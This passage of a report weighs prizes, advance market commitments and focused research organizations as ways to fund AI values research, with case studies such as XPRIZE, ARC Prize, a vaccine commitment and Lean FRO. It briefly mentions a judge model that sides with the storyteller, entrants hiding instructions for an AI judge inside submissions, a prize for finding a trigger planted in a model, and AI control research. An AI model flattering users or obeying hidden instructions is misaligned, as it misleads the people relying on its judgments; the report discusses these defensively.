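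Running one model 27 times would not match the last row of the table, because repetition averages out variation between runs but leaves every bias the runs share. For example, a model that tends to side with whoever is telling the story, as one described earlier often did, might rate one-sided moral essays too highly. High consistency between runs would not reveal this. Cortes and Lawrence make the same point about human committees, which would agree perfectly if they accepted papers by the number of references.

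An AI judge is also easier to practise on than a human jury, which gives each entrant one attempt. An entrant who knows which model the sponsor uses can score hundreds of drafts with it and submit the highest-scoring one, or hide instructions to the model in the file. Sponsors could keep the model secret, strip hidden text, and use the model's scores only to decide which essays need another human reader. For question A, on keeping moral advice consistent when somebody rewords a case, sponsors can avoid most of these problems by counting how many verdicts change on cases that entrants haven't seen.

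### Noise and conflicting values

Hesselberg and colleagues distinguish noise from legitimate differences of perspective. A tired judge who would score the same essay differently next week adds noise. A judge who thinks majority rule is the wrong way to settle moral disputes has a different perspective, and may consistently mark down an essay that defends it. Both lower the intraclass correlation (ICC), and most studies of peer review cannot separate them.

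Adding judges reduces only the random error in a jury's verdict. Suppose two essays on question B are equally well argued, one defending the majority view and the other defending advice that follows each user's own beliefs. Suppose also that 60% of the available judges favor the first position, that every judge gives one extra point to the essay they agree with, and that each score contains random error with a standard deviation of one point. With three judges drawn at random, the first essay wins about 58% of the time. With 25 judges it wins 72% of the time, and with 100 judges 88%. The larger jury is more reliable in the statistical sense, since a second jury from the same pool would probably pick the same winner. But the essays are equally good, so the extra judges only make the result a better measure of which position is more popular among them.

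A sponsor can find out which kind of disagreement it has by asking judges to score a few essays again some weeks later, without seeing their earlier scores. If their scores change, the problem is noise, and more judges will help. The judges disagree about values if they repeat their scores and agree only with colleagues who share their moral premises.

Separate scores can reduce the second problem. Cortes and Lawrence suggest scoring rigor, clarity, originality and significance separately, and letting the whole committee decide how to weigh them. On question B, judges with opposite views might agree that an argument has no gaps, even if they could never agree on its importance. The sponsor could then require a winning essay to earn high marks for rigor from both camps, much as the revised Gitcoin formula favors projects with support from different groups. Someone would still have to decide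 which camps deserve a place on the jury, which is close to the question the essays are supposed to answer.

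## The record of large prizes and advance market commitments

Sponsors of large prizes usually try to avoid disputes among judges by choosing a goal that is easy to verify, such as a flight across the Atlantic. Prizes for reaching a set goal, called inducement prizes, have become much more common. Kudymowa and colleagues cite a McKinsey study of 219 prizes worth at least $100,000, in which inducement prizes made up 3% of the money before 1991 and 78% between 1991 and 2007.

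### How often sponsors pay

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 inducement prizes. XPRIZE, a foundation that designs and runs contests with sponsors' money, organized 15 of them. Twelve had paid out, after a median of three years. One had paid part of the award, two had closed without a winner, and three were still open in 2024.

Twelve payouts from 15 finished contests is a success rate of 80%, but the list is only a set of examples. It counts the hundreds of contests on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, as a single success, and it leaves out a $15 million food contest that ended in 2024 without a grand prize. Cuéllar and colleagues also want to launch 18 prizes, which gives them some incentive to be optimistic.

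Prizes for a single hard feat have often taken longer to win. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022), a short and unfinished list, gives eight years for the aviation prize Charles Lindbergh won and 18 for the one Paul MacCready won. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems in 2000 and had awarded one of the prizes by 2022. The economic historian Zorina Khan, whose work Kudymowa and colleagues summarize, found that sponsors in the 18th and 19th centuries never awarded most of the prizes they offered. Their judges also made inconsistent decisions and seldom explained them.

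The prize money can be a small part of the cost of running a prize. Jim English, who wrote a book about cultural prizes, told McKinsey that a $50,000 prize might cost $500,000 or more to run, because the sponsor also has to publicize it, attract entries and pay staff.

### What entrants spend

XPRIZE announced its first contest, the Ansari XPRIZE for private spaceflight, in May 1996. A team led by the aircraft designer Burt Rutan won the $10 million prize on October 4, 2004. According to XPRIZE's *Mojave Aerospace Ventures Wins The Competition That Started It All*, the 26 teams together spent more than $100 million. IEEE Spectrum's *X Prize Upate* reported that the winning project alone cost more than twice the prize.

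Contest theory assumes that people compete only for the prize money and predicts that their combined spending will be less than the prize. The Ansari teams had other reasons to compete. The winner's backer, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, could afford a loss, and the entrepreneur Richard Branson licensed the technology to start a space tourism company.

Kudymowa and colleagues collected similar figures for other contests. Entrants in a lunar lander competition spent $20 million competing for $2 million, and one study estimated that entrants in DARPA's driverless vehicle race spent 50 times the purse. The same study estimated a ratio of 40 for the Ansari XPRIZE, but XPRIZE's own figure implies about ten, so none of these numbers is precise. Contests that attracted little interest are also less likely to have been studied. Kudymowa and colleagues guess that entrants in a typical large prize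 spend two to ten times the purse.

Khan thinks much of this spending is wasted, because the sponsor pays for one solution while the losers bear their own costs. Kudymowa and colleagues reply that losers learn from the work and can sometimes sell what they built.

A sponsor of values research should expect much less outside money. Companies and rich individuals back prize teams for publicity, future sales or a place in history. Thomas Kalil, quoted by Kudymowa and colleagues, doubted that most areas of science would attract such backers. An essay on question B, about whose values an assistant should follow when its users disagree, produces nothing to license. Its author might gain a reputation, but the prize money would have to cover most of the cost of the work.

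### Two prizes without a winner

The Google Lunar XPRIZE opened in 2007 with $30 million in prizes. According to Physics Today's *The demise of the Google Lunar X Prize* (2018), the $20 million grand prize was for the first privately funded team to land a spacecraft on the Moon, travel 500 meters across the surface and send back high-definition images. In January 2018, XPRIZE announced that none of the five remaining teams would launch before the March 31 deadline. It blamed fundraising, technical and regulatory difficulties.

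Nobody could dispute the result, because no team had launched. XPRIZE had paid more than $6 million for milestones, and the sponsor kept the rest. The teams and their parent companies had raised over $300 million, although some of that came from government contracts and from investors with other purposes. Khan objects that Google received ten years of publicity and information from the teams and never paid the grand prize. But entrants knew the terms, and a pull funder is supposed to keep its money if nobody succeeds.

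XPRIZE Feed the Next Billion began in December 2020 and ended with its finalists learning that there was no $10 million grand prize. It asked for substitutes for chicken breast or fish fillet that matched or outperformed the real thing in access, environmental sustainability, animal welfare, nutrition, taste and texture (XPRIZE, 2024). According to AgFunderNews' *‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand prize*, the top three teams were to receive $7 million, $2 million and $1 million.

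Midway through the contest, a new rule gave the main sponsor, an Abu Dhabi government body, a 90-day right of first refusal over contestants' future investments and licensing deals. Several companies left, arguing that no firm seeking venture capital could accept this. Six teams reached the finals in July 2024, but none won the grand prize.

Four of the finalists said in a joint statement that they had met all the pass/fail criteria, and that under the rules the three highest scorers should then have won. One judge replied that no team had reached the minimum scores. A contestant answered that the public guidelines didn't mention any minimum. XPRIZE pointed to its small print, which gives judges "sole and absolute discretion" to declare no winner.

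The judges may have been right about the food, but the teams had decided how much to spend based on the published rules. Two contestants told AgFunderNews that they would not have entered if they had known what would happen. XPRIZE could have avoided the dispute by publishing a minimum score at the start, or by promising to pay the best entrant whatever its score. That promise would have kept the teams' trust, but XPRIZE might have had to pay $10 million for mediocre fillets.

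The criteria also conflicted. More salt improves the taste but worsens the nutrition, and one contestant said that matching the protein content of meat could make a product less pleasant to eat and harder to sell. A study of the Automotive XPRIZE, which Kudymowa and colleagues summarize, found a similar problem with efficient cars. Safety and manufacturing cost mattered as well as fuel consumption, and the organizers could not foresee or measure every relevant factor. An essay prize on question B would be even harder to judge, because the food judges could compare entries with a real chicken breast.

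### ARC Prize: a scoreboard and a jury

ARC Prize is an annual AI competition that pays separately for high scores and for good ideas. Its ARC-AGI puzzles show a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle follows a different rule. At least two ordinary people have solved each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2. A computer scores the entries on unpublished puzzles, so entrants can't memorize the answers.

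*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 competition and the best team solved 24% of the hidden puzzles. The five highest scorers shared $50,000. Judges also read 90 papers and gave $75,000 to the best three and $2,500 to each runner-up.

First prize for papers went to a method that uses a small neural network, with 7 million adjustable numbers. It solved 8% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a third of the winning score. Third prize went to an even smaller system that had no training before it saw a puzzle and solved 4%. Judging by scores alone would have undervalued both ideas. But a different jury might have picked other papers, since reviewers at machine learning conferences agree little about which work is best.

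A year later, entrants had largely solved the puzzles. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams scored above 85%, the threshold for the grand prize, and shared a $150,000 bonus pool. Yi-Chia Chen won the grand prize with 91.25%, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). In a separate contest, ARC-AGI-3, AI systems play simple video games without being told the rules or the goal. The team Tufa Labs won with 72.56%.

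The prize money probably bought only part of this improvement. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The system runs on a freely available language model, compressed to fit the contest's limited hardware, and Frieder attributes its score to many complementary choices rather than one breakthrough. Tufa Labs credited much of its progress to better underlying models. AI companies were already paying to develop such models for their own reasons. The contest paid people to adapt them, run them cheaply and publish their methods.

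Entrants in a long contest usually have a reason to hide their progress from rivals. To counter this, ARC Prize (2026) paid $37,500 to the three teams with the best open-source entries to ARC-AGI-3 by June 30, months before the contest ended. Tufa Labs won that award too, and other teams could then study its method.

Even on a machine-scored test, the score depends on how the organizers run it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and lets it keep notes. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that it scored 99.9% with a different setup, called a provider adapter. A sponsor of question A, on keeping moral advice consistent when somebody rewords a case, would also have to specify whether the assistant may keep notes between cases and how long it may think.

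### The vaccine commitment, step by step

An advance market commitment (AMC) pays for a product unit by unit. Donors first tried one with vaccines against pneumococcus. The World Health Organization estimated that this bacterium killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kudymowa and colleagues describe the program, drawing largely on the account by Kremer, Levin and Snyder.

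In 2007 the Gates Foundation and five governments pledged $1.5 billion through Gavi, an organization that buys vaccines for poorer countries. They expected the 73 eligible countries to need 200 million doses a year. Manufacturers then competed for ten-year supply contracts, which capped the price at $3.50 a dose. A manufacturer that committed to supplying a given share of the 200 million doses earned the same share of the $1.5 billion. For example, a manufacturer that committed to 30 million doses a year would earn 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

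The donors paid this money as a top-up on each of the first doses sold, so the manufacturer received it early, when it had a factory to pay for. Spread over all 300 million doses in the ten-year contract, $225 million comes to 75 cents a dose. Once the top-up money ran out, the manufacturer had to supply the remaining doses for no more than $3.50 each. The recipient countries paid part of the price under Gavi's usual rules.

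Prices later fell below the cap. The first two manufacturers, Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, lowered theirs to $2.90, and in 2019 the Serum Institute of India qualified with a vaccine priced at $2. Lower-income countries in the Americas that bought outside the program were paying $12 or more.

By 2016, 60 of the 73 countries were distributing the pneumococcal vaccine, with enough doses for more than 50 million children a year. Kremer and colleagues compared its spread with that of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. They calculated that the slower pace would have meant losing over 12 million years of healthy life. The result is encouraging, but it rests on a comparison with one other vaccine, which may have spread slowly for unrelated reasons.

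### Research or production?

The forum post *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* credits the program with speeding up both the development and distribution of vaccines by about five years. The rotavirus comparison supports only the claim about distribution. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that other manufacturers were already developing theirs when the AMC began. Poorer countries lacked the vaccine because of its price.

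Snyder accepts this and says it was deliberate. Economists first proposed AMCs for products that were still a long way off, such as a malaria vaccine, but the designers of the first program chose a pneumococcal vaccine that was nearly ready. The main obstacle was the cost of building enough factories. The program is therefore evidence that an AMC can expand production. Kudymowa and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet tested whether an AMC can lead to the invention of a product that is still a long way off.

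MSF also thinks the donors overpaid because they knew little about the manufacturers' costs. By its count, 82% of the $1.5 billion went to Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the two companies would probably have accepted a lower price. They defend the generous offer because they consider overpaying a much smaller mistake than setting the price too low, which might have left children without vaccines.

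The program was also short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, and 23 countries had to delay introducing the vaccine. According to MSF, the contracts relied on forecasts that turned out too low, and the manufacturers built only enough capacity to meet them.

Frontier, a $925 million commitment to buy carbon removal, is closer to the original idea. When it began in 2022, buyers had only ever spent about $30 million on carbon removal, according to *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*. The guarantee of a buyer is meant to persuade entrepreneurs and investors to develop methods that are still too expensive for a mass market. Snyder regards Frontier as a mixture of push and pull funding, so even a clear success would not show what the purchase guarantee had achieved by itself.

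### Why an idea has no quantity

An AMC needs a product sold in units, a specification for acceptable units, a quantity to buy, and somebody who will use what the donors pay for. The vaccine program had all four. Vaccines come in doses, regulators can test them, the donors could estimate how many doses children would need, and health ministries had to want the product enough to pay part of the price. Carbon removal is measured in tonnes and can be physically tested, but it has no individual user like a vaccinated child. The specification therefore matters more, because no customer will complain if a tonne of carbon dioxide leaks back into the air.

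Snyder uses Ebola vaccines to show that the quantity sold can be a poor measure of a product's value. If donors promised $10 per dose, an excellent vaccine might stop an outbreak after 50,000 doses and earn its maker $500,000, while a poor one that let the disease spread might sell 500,000 doses and earn $5 million. Snyder therefore prefers a fixed prize for Ebola, or a payment based on the harm the vaccine prevents.

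Arguments have the same problem in an extreme form. If somebody found a convincing answer to question B, every AI company could use a single published copy. Donors would have no reason to promise to buy more than one, and a promise to buy one copy is a prize. The donors could instead pay each time a company adopted the answer, but companies may adopt a principle because it is cheap or popular rather than because the argument for it is convincing.

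The philosopher Jørn Sønderholm raised a related objection to vaccine AMCs. A government might choose a less effective vaccine because the better one has harmless side effects that its people find offensive, and donors would then have to subsidize the worse product. There is a case for respecting that choice. But if donors paid for each user who chose a moral adviser, they would end up subsidizing advisers who take their users' side, because many people prefer them.

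### Proposals for AI safety

Several writers now want to use pull funding for AI safety, partly because they expect much larger donations. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney recommends prizes when the eventual winner is hard to predict, a solution is easy to check, and publicity would help. The most promising target by this standard is compute verification, ways for outsiders to check how somebody is using AI chips. Donors could promise to buy a set number of devices that let a data center run existing AI models but not train new ones. They could also offer a prize for a working prototype that meets targets for cost and quality.

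These devices satisfy most of the conditions for an AMC. They come in units, engineers can test them, and the number of data centers gives a rough estimate of how many are needed. But companies that want to train new models do not want to install them, so donors could end up paying for unused devices unless governments agreed to require them.

Delaney also thinks prizes could work for AI control, the study of how to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it has bad aims. Entrants could try to get a weak model to catch a stronger model's harmful actions with a minimum reliability and a fixed amount of computing. Solutions to some problems in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, are also easy to check. For example, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger they had planted in a model. But the field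 changes so quickly that a prize for one approach might be out of date within a year.

Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. A sponsor could offer billions of dollars for a solution that a diverse panel of researchers agrees has succeeded. But progress will probably come in many small steps, which a single final prize would reward poorly. Annual awards for the best paper would fit better, but they would take up expert judges' time. AI policy is "probably not a good fit" for prizes because people disagree about what good policy work looks like. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to question B.

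Delaney also argues that donors can invest the money until they have to pay a prize, and that by then AI systems may be able to help judge the entries. A commenter objects that researchers care about the delay too. If everybody can double their money in a year, $1 million today is worth as much to a researcher as $2 million next year, and the donor gains nothing by waiting.

Another comment proposes a $1 billion retroactive prize for whoever "most made things go well" in each of ten years. Ten juries, one a year, would judge each year's work and award $10 million each. Work that looked minor at first would get nine more chances, and no single jury would decide everything. Researchers would still have to guess what future juries will value, and the comment acknowledges that the plan depends on choosing good juries. For question B, ten juries might favor ten different answers, which would at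 least show a sponsor how much the verdict depends on the judges.

Cuéllar and colleagues propose prizes of at least $1 million for each of 18 goals, including what they call equity-improving AI. The winner would have to use AI in a setting such as government and provide clear evidence that it had improved "some measure of equity". This usefully turns a disputed value into something judges can check, but it leaves the choice of measure open. One entrant could reduce differences in waiting times between neighborhoods, while another gave more help to the people in greatest need. If both succeeded, the judges would have to decide which kind of equity mattered more.

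For topics with little research so far, they also suggest funding a research center for three to five years. The center could develop the test for the related prize but could not compete for it. This would suit values research, where most of the difficulty is deciding what to measure, and a grant fits that work better than a prize.

### What a sponsor could buy for question B

The easiest part of question B to measure is whether people with opposing moral views find the same advice acceptable. A sponsor could write a hundred questions like the one about the father who can no longer live alone, and recruit 500 people who believe that children owe their parents care at home and 500 who do not. Each person would read one of the assistant's answers and say whether it was acceptable. The assistant's score would be the lower of the two groups' approval rates.

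If the best current assistant scored 40%, the sponsor could offer a prize for reaching 60% with new questions and new readers. With 500 readers in each group, the standard error would be about two percentage points, so a 20-point gain would be very unlikely to come from luck alone. The sponsor should also require that readers can tell what the answer recommends, so that an assistant can't win by being vague. As with the fillets, it should publish every minimum before anyone enters.

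An AMC could pay for repeated tests of this kind. Every new assistant needs a new test, and the secret questions need replacing over time. Chollet and colleagues warn that even unpublished puzzles may leak once commercial models have seen them. Suppose a test costs $50,000 and AI companies will pay $20,000 for one. Donors could promise to add $30,000 for each of the first 40 tests, for a total of $1.2 million. In return, the testing organization would agree to charge no more than $20,000 for a set number of later tests, much as the vaccine manufacturers accepted a cap of $3.50. The organization could afford this only if its costs fell with experience, so the donors would need a good estimate of those costs before fixing the price.

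The companies' payments would show that they found the tests useful, but perhaps only for advertising. A company would also prefer a tester with a reputation for high scores. The donors should therefore assign testers to the companies and publish every result, including the bad ones.

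## The record of focused research organizations

Before donors can offer a prize for better moral advice or pay for repeated tests of it, somebody has to build the test. That takes engineers and survey staff several years and produces little revenue and few academic papers. A focused research organization (FRO), set up for a few years to build one thing, suits this work. *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (Rodriques and Marblestone, 2020) called on the US government to create 16 FROs over four years for about $1 billion. According to an essay from the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organization, federal agencies were not ready to try the idea, so philanthropists paid for the first ones.

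### Between a university and a company

Universities reward individual credit, which discourages researchers from spending years on a shared system. Companies reward teamwork but need something to sell. The Federation of American Scientists describes the work that falls between them as "neither profitable nor publishable".

One example is Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. Making Lean faster and easier to use helps everyone who writes proofs in it, but such work doesn't make an academic career. The Sloan Foundation, which helped pay for Lean's focused research organization, concluded that the usual academic structures and incentives were poorly suited to this work.

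Convergent Research, which has launched most FROs, finds projects by questioning scientists, running workshops and inviting proposals. If a funder is interested, the founders write a long technical plan that names their milestones and explains how other researchers will use the results. After outside experts review the plan, a chief executive hires a full-time team, often including engineers at industry wages. Rodriques and Marblestone suggested a budget of $25 million to $75 million over five to seven years, roughly ten times a typical academic grant. If the team makes a discovery outside its mission, it should hand the discovery to other researchers and continue its planned work.

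Convergent Research turns down projects that an existing institution could do. It also lists common mistakes in proposals, such as hiring 20 of the best researchers and letting each pursue their own speculative project in the same building. Another is working directly on a field's biggest intellectual challenge when a dull piece of infrastructure might help more.

### Milestones and endings

Many early FRO proposals modeled their milestones on those of DARPA, which writes specific numerical goals into its contracts. Marblestone and Gamick found that teams could not forecast the right milestones years ahead. They now advise a team to keep one long-term goal fixed, revise its near-term goals several times a year, and set "go/no-go" points at which it may abandon the project.

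Letting a team revise its goals probably makes for better research, but it makes failure harder to see. A funder can tell when a team has missed a fixed milestone, but if the goals keep changing, someone has to judge whether each change is sensible or an excuse. Convergent does this by sitting on the boards of its FROs and holding them to their most important milestones. It knows the projects well, but it also helped choose them and uses their success to raise money.

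In the 2020 design, an FRO closes at the end of its term, and a funder renews it only if an extension would achieve as much as the original investment. Another organization then needs to take over its product, which could be a permanent foundation, a government program or a company. A fixed end prevents an FRO from taking on new missions just to survive. But it also removes the threat that discourages shirking in Maurer and Scotchmer's model, where researchers who shirk lose their future grants. Staff still have a career incentive to work hard, and Convergent expects the people at a successful FRO to become the leading experts in the field it opens up.

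Rodriques has since softened the original rules. In *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, a Federation of American Scientists interview with him and Marblestone, he said that a mission that needs three or seven years should get that long, and that some missions might need several projects instead of one. He called the model "still an experiment, or really many experiments".

### Lean, proteins and brain maps

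Convergent Research has raised almost $400 million since 2021 from more than 30 donors and institutions. Ten focused research organizations have launched in the United States, so the average is at most about $40 million each. Most are still running, so their results so far are largely intermediate.

Lean FRO began in July 2023 with a five-year mission to make Lean self-sustaining. Its early support included $5 million from Simons Foundation International, and in July 2025 the financier Alex Gerko gave $5 million to improve its users' tools, according to a presentation by Lean FRO. Gerko gave a separate $5 million to Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.

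In its first year, Lean FRO tracked five measures. Monthly users rose by 49%, courses that used Lean by 89%, and software packages by 372%. The fourth measure, the time needed to check a million lines of code, was harder to reduce. The team considered replacing the fifth because nobody could calculate it reliably. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written in Lean. Marblestone says that AI companies worth more than $1 billion have grown up partly because of these tools.

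It is hard to say how much of this Lean owes to the FRO. Leonardo de Moura created the language in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts that mathematicians had already used it to check a difficult new proof by Peter Scholze in 2021, and that a donor gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million that autumn for a center devoted to it. Convergent made its first approach a week later. Convergent was backing a tool that was already succeeding, and AI companies then found a use for it that increased demand. Growth figures alone can't show whether the FRO was essential in keeping up with that demand, though it may well have been.

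In September 2026 Lean FRO switched from yearly to six-month plans because its field was moving too fast. It also decided not to build a debugger, a program for finding faults in code, because AI agents had become good at finding them. Users still often ask for one. Under a contract that named the debugger as a milestone, the funder would have paid for a tool that was becoming less valuable.

The Parallel Squared Technology Institute had a clearer numerical target, which was to measure the proteins in single cells at a hundredth of the existing cost. By late 2025, Marblestone put the improvement in the cost-performance of protein measurement at 27-fold. Two more doublings would bring it to about a hundredfold, if both figures measure the same thing. The institute began with a share of a $50 million commitment from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organization, and the investor Ken Griffin.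 The same commitment launched a second FRO, EvE Bio, which has released what Marblestone calls the largest map of which drugs act on which targets in the body.

E11 Bio, founded in 2021, wants to make maps of the brain's wiring much cheaper. Much of the cost comes from people correcting errors in computer tracing of each nerve cell. E11 Bio's method, PRISM, labels cells with combinations of proteins so that software can correct more of the errors. E11 Bio (2024) expected this to cut the cost of mapping a whole brain at least a hundredfold. Ten months later, *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reported that PRISM made tracing more accurate in a pilot study of part of a mouse's brain. A pilot on one region cannot confirm the saving for a whole brain. E11 Bio also released the tools, methods and data.

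### Who judges success

Marblestone and Gamick define true success as a "scaled revolution" across a field, like the one that followed the Human Genome Project. Such a change could take decades to show, so for now the evidence comes mainly from the organizations and their backers. Marblestone told MIT that the first open-source tools were concrete evidence that FROs are effective, "because no other entity could have released these ...". That claim most needs testing, because the tools show that FROs can produce useful things, but not that a university laboratory with $40 million and a full-time engineering team would have failed to do the same.

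No study has yet compared FROs with other organizations that had similar money and goals. Azoulay and colleagues could compare Howard Hughes investigators with similar biologists because all of them published papers that others could cite. Ten FROs in different fields have no such common measure, so a fivefold growth in software packages can't be compared with a 27-fold improvement in measuring proteins. Each numerical target is still useful on its own. If E11 Bio says it has cut the cost of brain mapping a hundredfold, another laboratory can use the released method and calculate its own costs.

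A funder could learn more by keeping records on the projects it nearly chose. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Convergent Research received nearly 100 applications in one open call, trained five founding teams, and launched two focused research organizations in April 2026. The initial awards were £14 million for Meridial, which maps connections in living brains, and £7 million for Echo Labs, which measures ecosystems (Convergent Research, 2026). The funders could follow the other three teams for ten years to see whether good projects find money elsewhere. Three teams are too few to settle that question, but the teams from several such calls might be enough.

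### Tech Labs and X-Labs

The US government is now trying a version of the model on a larger scale. *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, a 2025 Institute for Progress proposal by the think tank's co-founder Caleb Watney, called for 25 independent laboratories. Each would receive $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. By comparison, a standard project grant from the National Institutes of Health pays around $600,000 a year.

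Watney distinguishes two kinds of laboratory. For an "X02" laboratory, which resembles an FRO, the funder starts from a well-defined obstacle, such as a missing dataset, and looks for a team that can remove it. An "X01" laboratory does open-ended basic science, and the funder bets on "people, not projects". Of two further awards, one would support organizations that find and fund others, and the other would support new teams that need $1 million to $3 million to test a plan.

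At most 70% of the laboratories could win a second term, so with 25 laboratories, at least eight would lose their funding even if all of them did well. This would make room for newcomers and keep some pressure on the rest, but the pressure could harm an X01 laboratory. Ederer and Manso found that people explored less when poor early results could end their game, and a seven-year term only partly removes that danger.

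The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced its own program, Tech Labs, in December 2025. It promised full-time teams autonomy over their work and funding tied to milestones. In May 2026 NSF renamed the program X-Labs and committed $1.5 billion over ten years. According to Physics World, chosen teams first get $1.5 million for nine months of planning, and those that advance get $10 million to $50 million a year for two or three years. In December 2026 NSF named the first seven teams it intended to fund, including one from Convergent. All seven are building scientific instruments.

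NSF took the name from Watney's proposal but only part of the plan. Its laboratories work towards milestones, as an X02 laboratory would, but their main funding is for a shorter term. NSF also wants them to produce "commercially viable platforms ready for private investment", whereas Rodriques had advised using the money for work that is far from any market or free to all, because the private sector already does the rest. Physics World reports the criticism that NSF might pay for the program by cutting its existing directorates' budgets by as much as 30%. In that case, the program would be worthwhile only if the new laboratories outperformed the research they replaced.

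None of the NSF program's five topics for 2026 concerns AI safety or values. The topics are AI for physical systems, instruments, quantum technology, biological sequences and the physical limits of computing. Values research would also fit the program's commercial aim badly, because investors are not looking to buy work on questions such as moral disagreement.

### FROs for AI safety

Convergent Research's *Focused Research Organizations* lists ten American FROs, none of which does values research. It places two of them, CHI-FRO and E11 Bio, under artificial intelligence. CHI-FRO is building computer models of the human mind, which might explain how people reach moral judgments, but not which judgments an assistant should respect. Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* gives AI safety as one hoped-for use of that organization's brain maps. That benefit is distant, because somebody would first have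 to map a brain and then learn something from it about building safe machines.

Other proposals have come closer to values research. ARIA's call covered mathematics for safe AI, and one of the five teams it trained was working on AI governance through computer hardware, but neither of the two FROs launched in April 2026 works on these topics. Marblestone and Gamick wrote in 2025 that Convergent was looking into FROs for controlling AI systems and for software that helps large groups of citizens deliberate. The deliberation software is the closest of these to values research.

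### Resolution, a laboratory without a fixed product

The non-profit Resolution, launched as Sequent, works on the alignment problem. It is larger than any of these and has a different design. Its founders come from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group that applies pure mathematics to the way AI systems learn. They planned to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. In July 2026 the organization announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, $52 million of it conditional. The unconditional $108 million alone is at least twice the usual budget of an FRO.

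Unlike an FRO, which bets on one product, Resolution is making several research bets, "all of which could fail". It hopes that success in any of them would give people good reason, before they build a superintelligent system, to expect that system to behave well. For example, its researchers want to prove that, under certain assumptions, a training method makes the chance of unsafe behavior tolerably low if training runs long enough and uses enough data. They do not expect to prove this for real neural networks, but they hope to bring real training closer to the conditions in which the proof holds.

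Resolution argues for a single large organization because each line of research can fill gaps in another. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge their answers more easily. Game theory might show that honest arguments win when both systems play as well as possible, but that result would be useless if training never got them to play that well. Learning theory could help determine whether it does. Separate groups that exchanged ideas only every six months would do so four to six times in the two or three years that Resolution thinks may be available.

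Resolution's research directors will choose their own topics and staff, which should keep the laboratory from settling on one approach too soon. However, its hiring could make it harder for other groups to recruit. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may be competing for them with other new organizations. It also does not plan to take on researchers who still need a lot of mentoring.

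A funder cannot judge Resolution by a list of products. Some of its results will be easy to check, since a computer can verify a proof written in Lean. But its founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and a correct proof about the wrong definition of safety would be of little use. They would also count a demonstration that alignment is very difficult as a useful result. Resolution is therefore much closer to Watney's X01 laboratory than to an FRO, and its funder relies mostly on the founders' judgment.

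### A dataset, a deliberation tool and question B

An FRO could build a shared dataset of moral judgments. If it collected verdicts on 5,000 dilemmas from 50 people in each of 20 countries, it would have 5 million judgments, which would cost $1.5 million at 30 cents each. Fifteen staff at $200,000 a year for four years would cost another $12 million. The $13.5 million total is below the usual range for an FRO, and most of it would pay staff to write, translate and test the cases carefully.

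The team could set milestones for each year. After the first year, it might give some participants the same dilemmas again, a month after they first answered them. If a third of them reversed their verdicts, the questions would be too unclear to use, and the team would have to rewrite them or stop. When the project ended, a university library or a statistics agency could take over the data.

The same organization could write the test for question A, on keeping moral advice consistent when somebody rewords a case, and replace any dilemmas that leak. Running an FRO just to improve one assistant's score would be wasteful, because AI companies and small teams can do that. The FRO should build the test and leave the prize to others, as Cuéllar and colleagues suggested for their research centers.

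A deliberation tool would also suit the model. It might bring together people who disagree about whether children have a duty to care for their parents at home, and help them look for advice that both sides accept. The team could aim to cut the cost per participant from $200 to $10, and to have each side describe the other's view in terms the other side calls fair. Its designers would still have to decide whom to invite and when a proposal counts as accepted. Publishing the software would let other groups change those rules and see whether the outcome changes.

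Work toward a justified answer to question B, about whose values an assistant should follow when its users disagree, has no such milestones. Marblestone advises founders to say what they will build, not merely propose to "investigate a question." A team could promise a book in the third year and adoption by two AI companies in the fifth, but it could meet both targets with a bad answer. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that the targets would draw effort away from the thinking needed for a good one.

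The structure of an FRO would cause a further problem, because Marblestone wants everyone on a founding team to agree completely about its main goal. This helps when the goal is a cheaper brain map, but on question B, a founder who had already settled on majority rule would tend to hire people who agreed, and the team would lack the critics most likely to find its mistakes. Even if critics did join, a chief executive could not end an argument about moral authority the way they could end one about the budget. Independent research groups with different starting points, as at Resolution, would handle such disagreement better.

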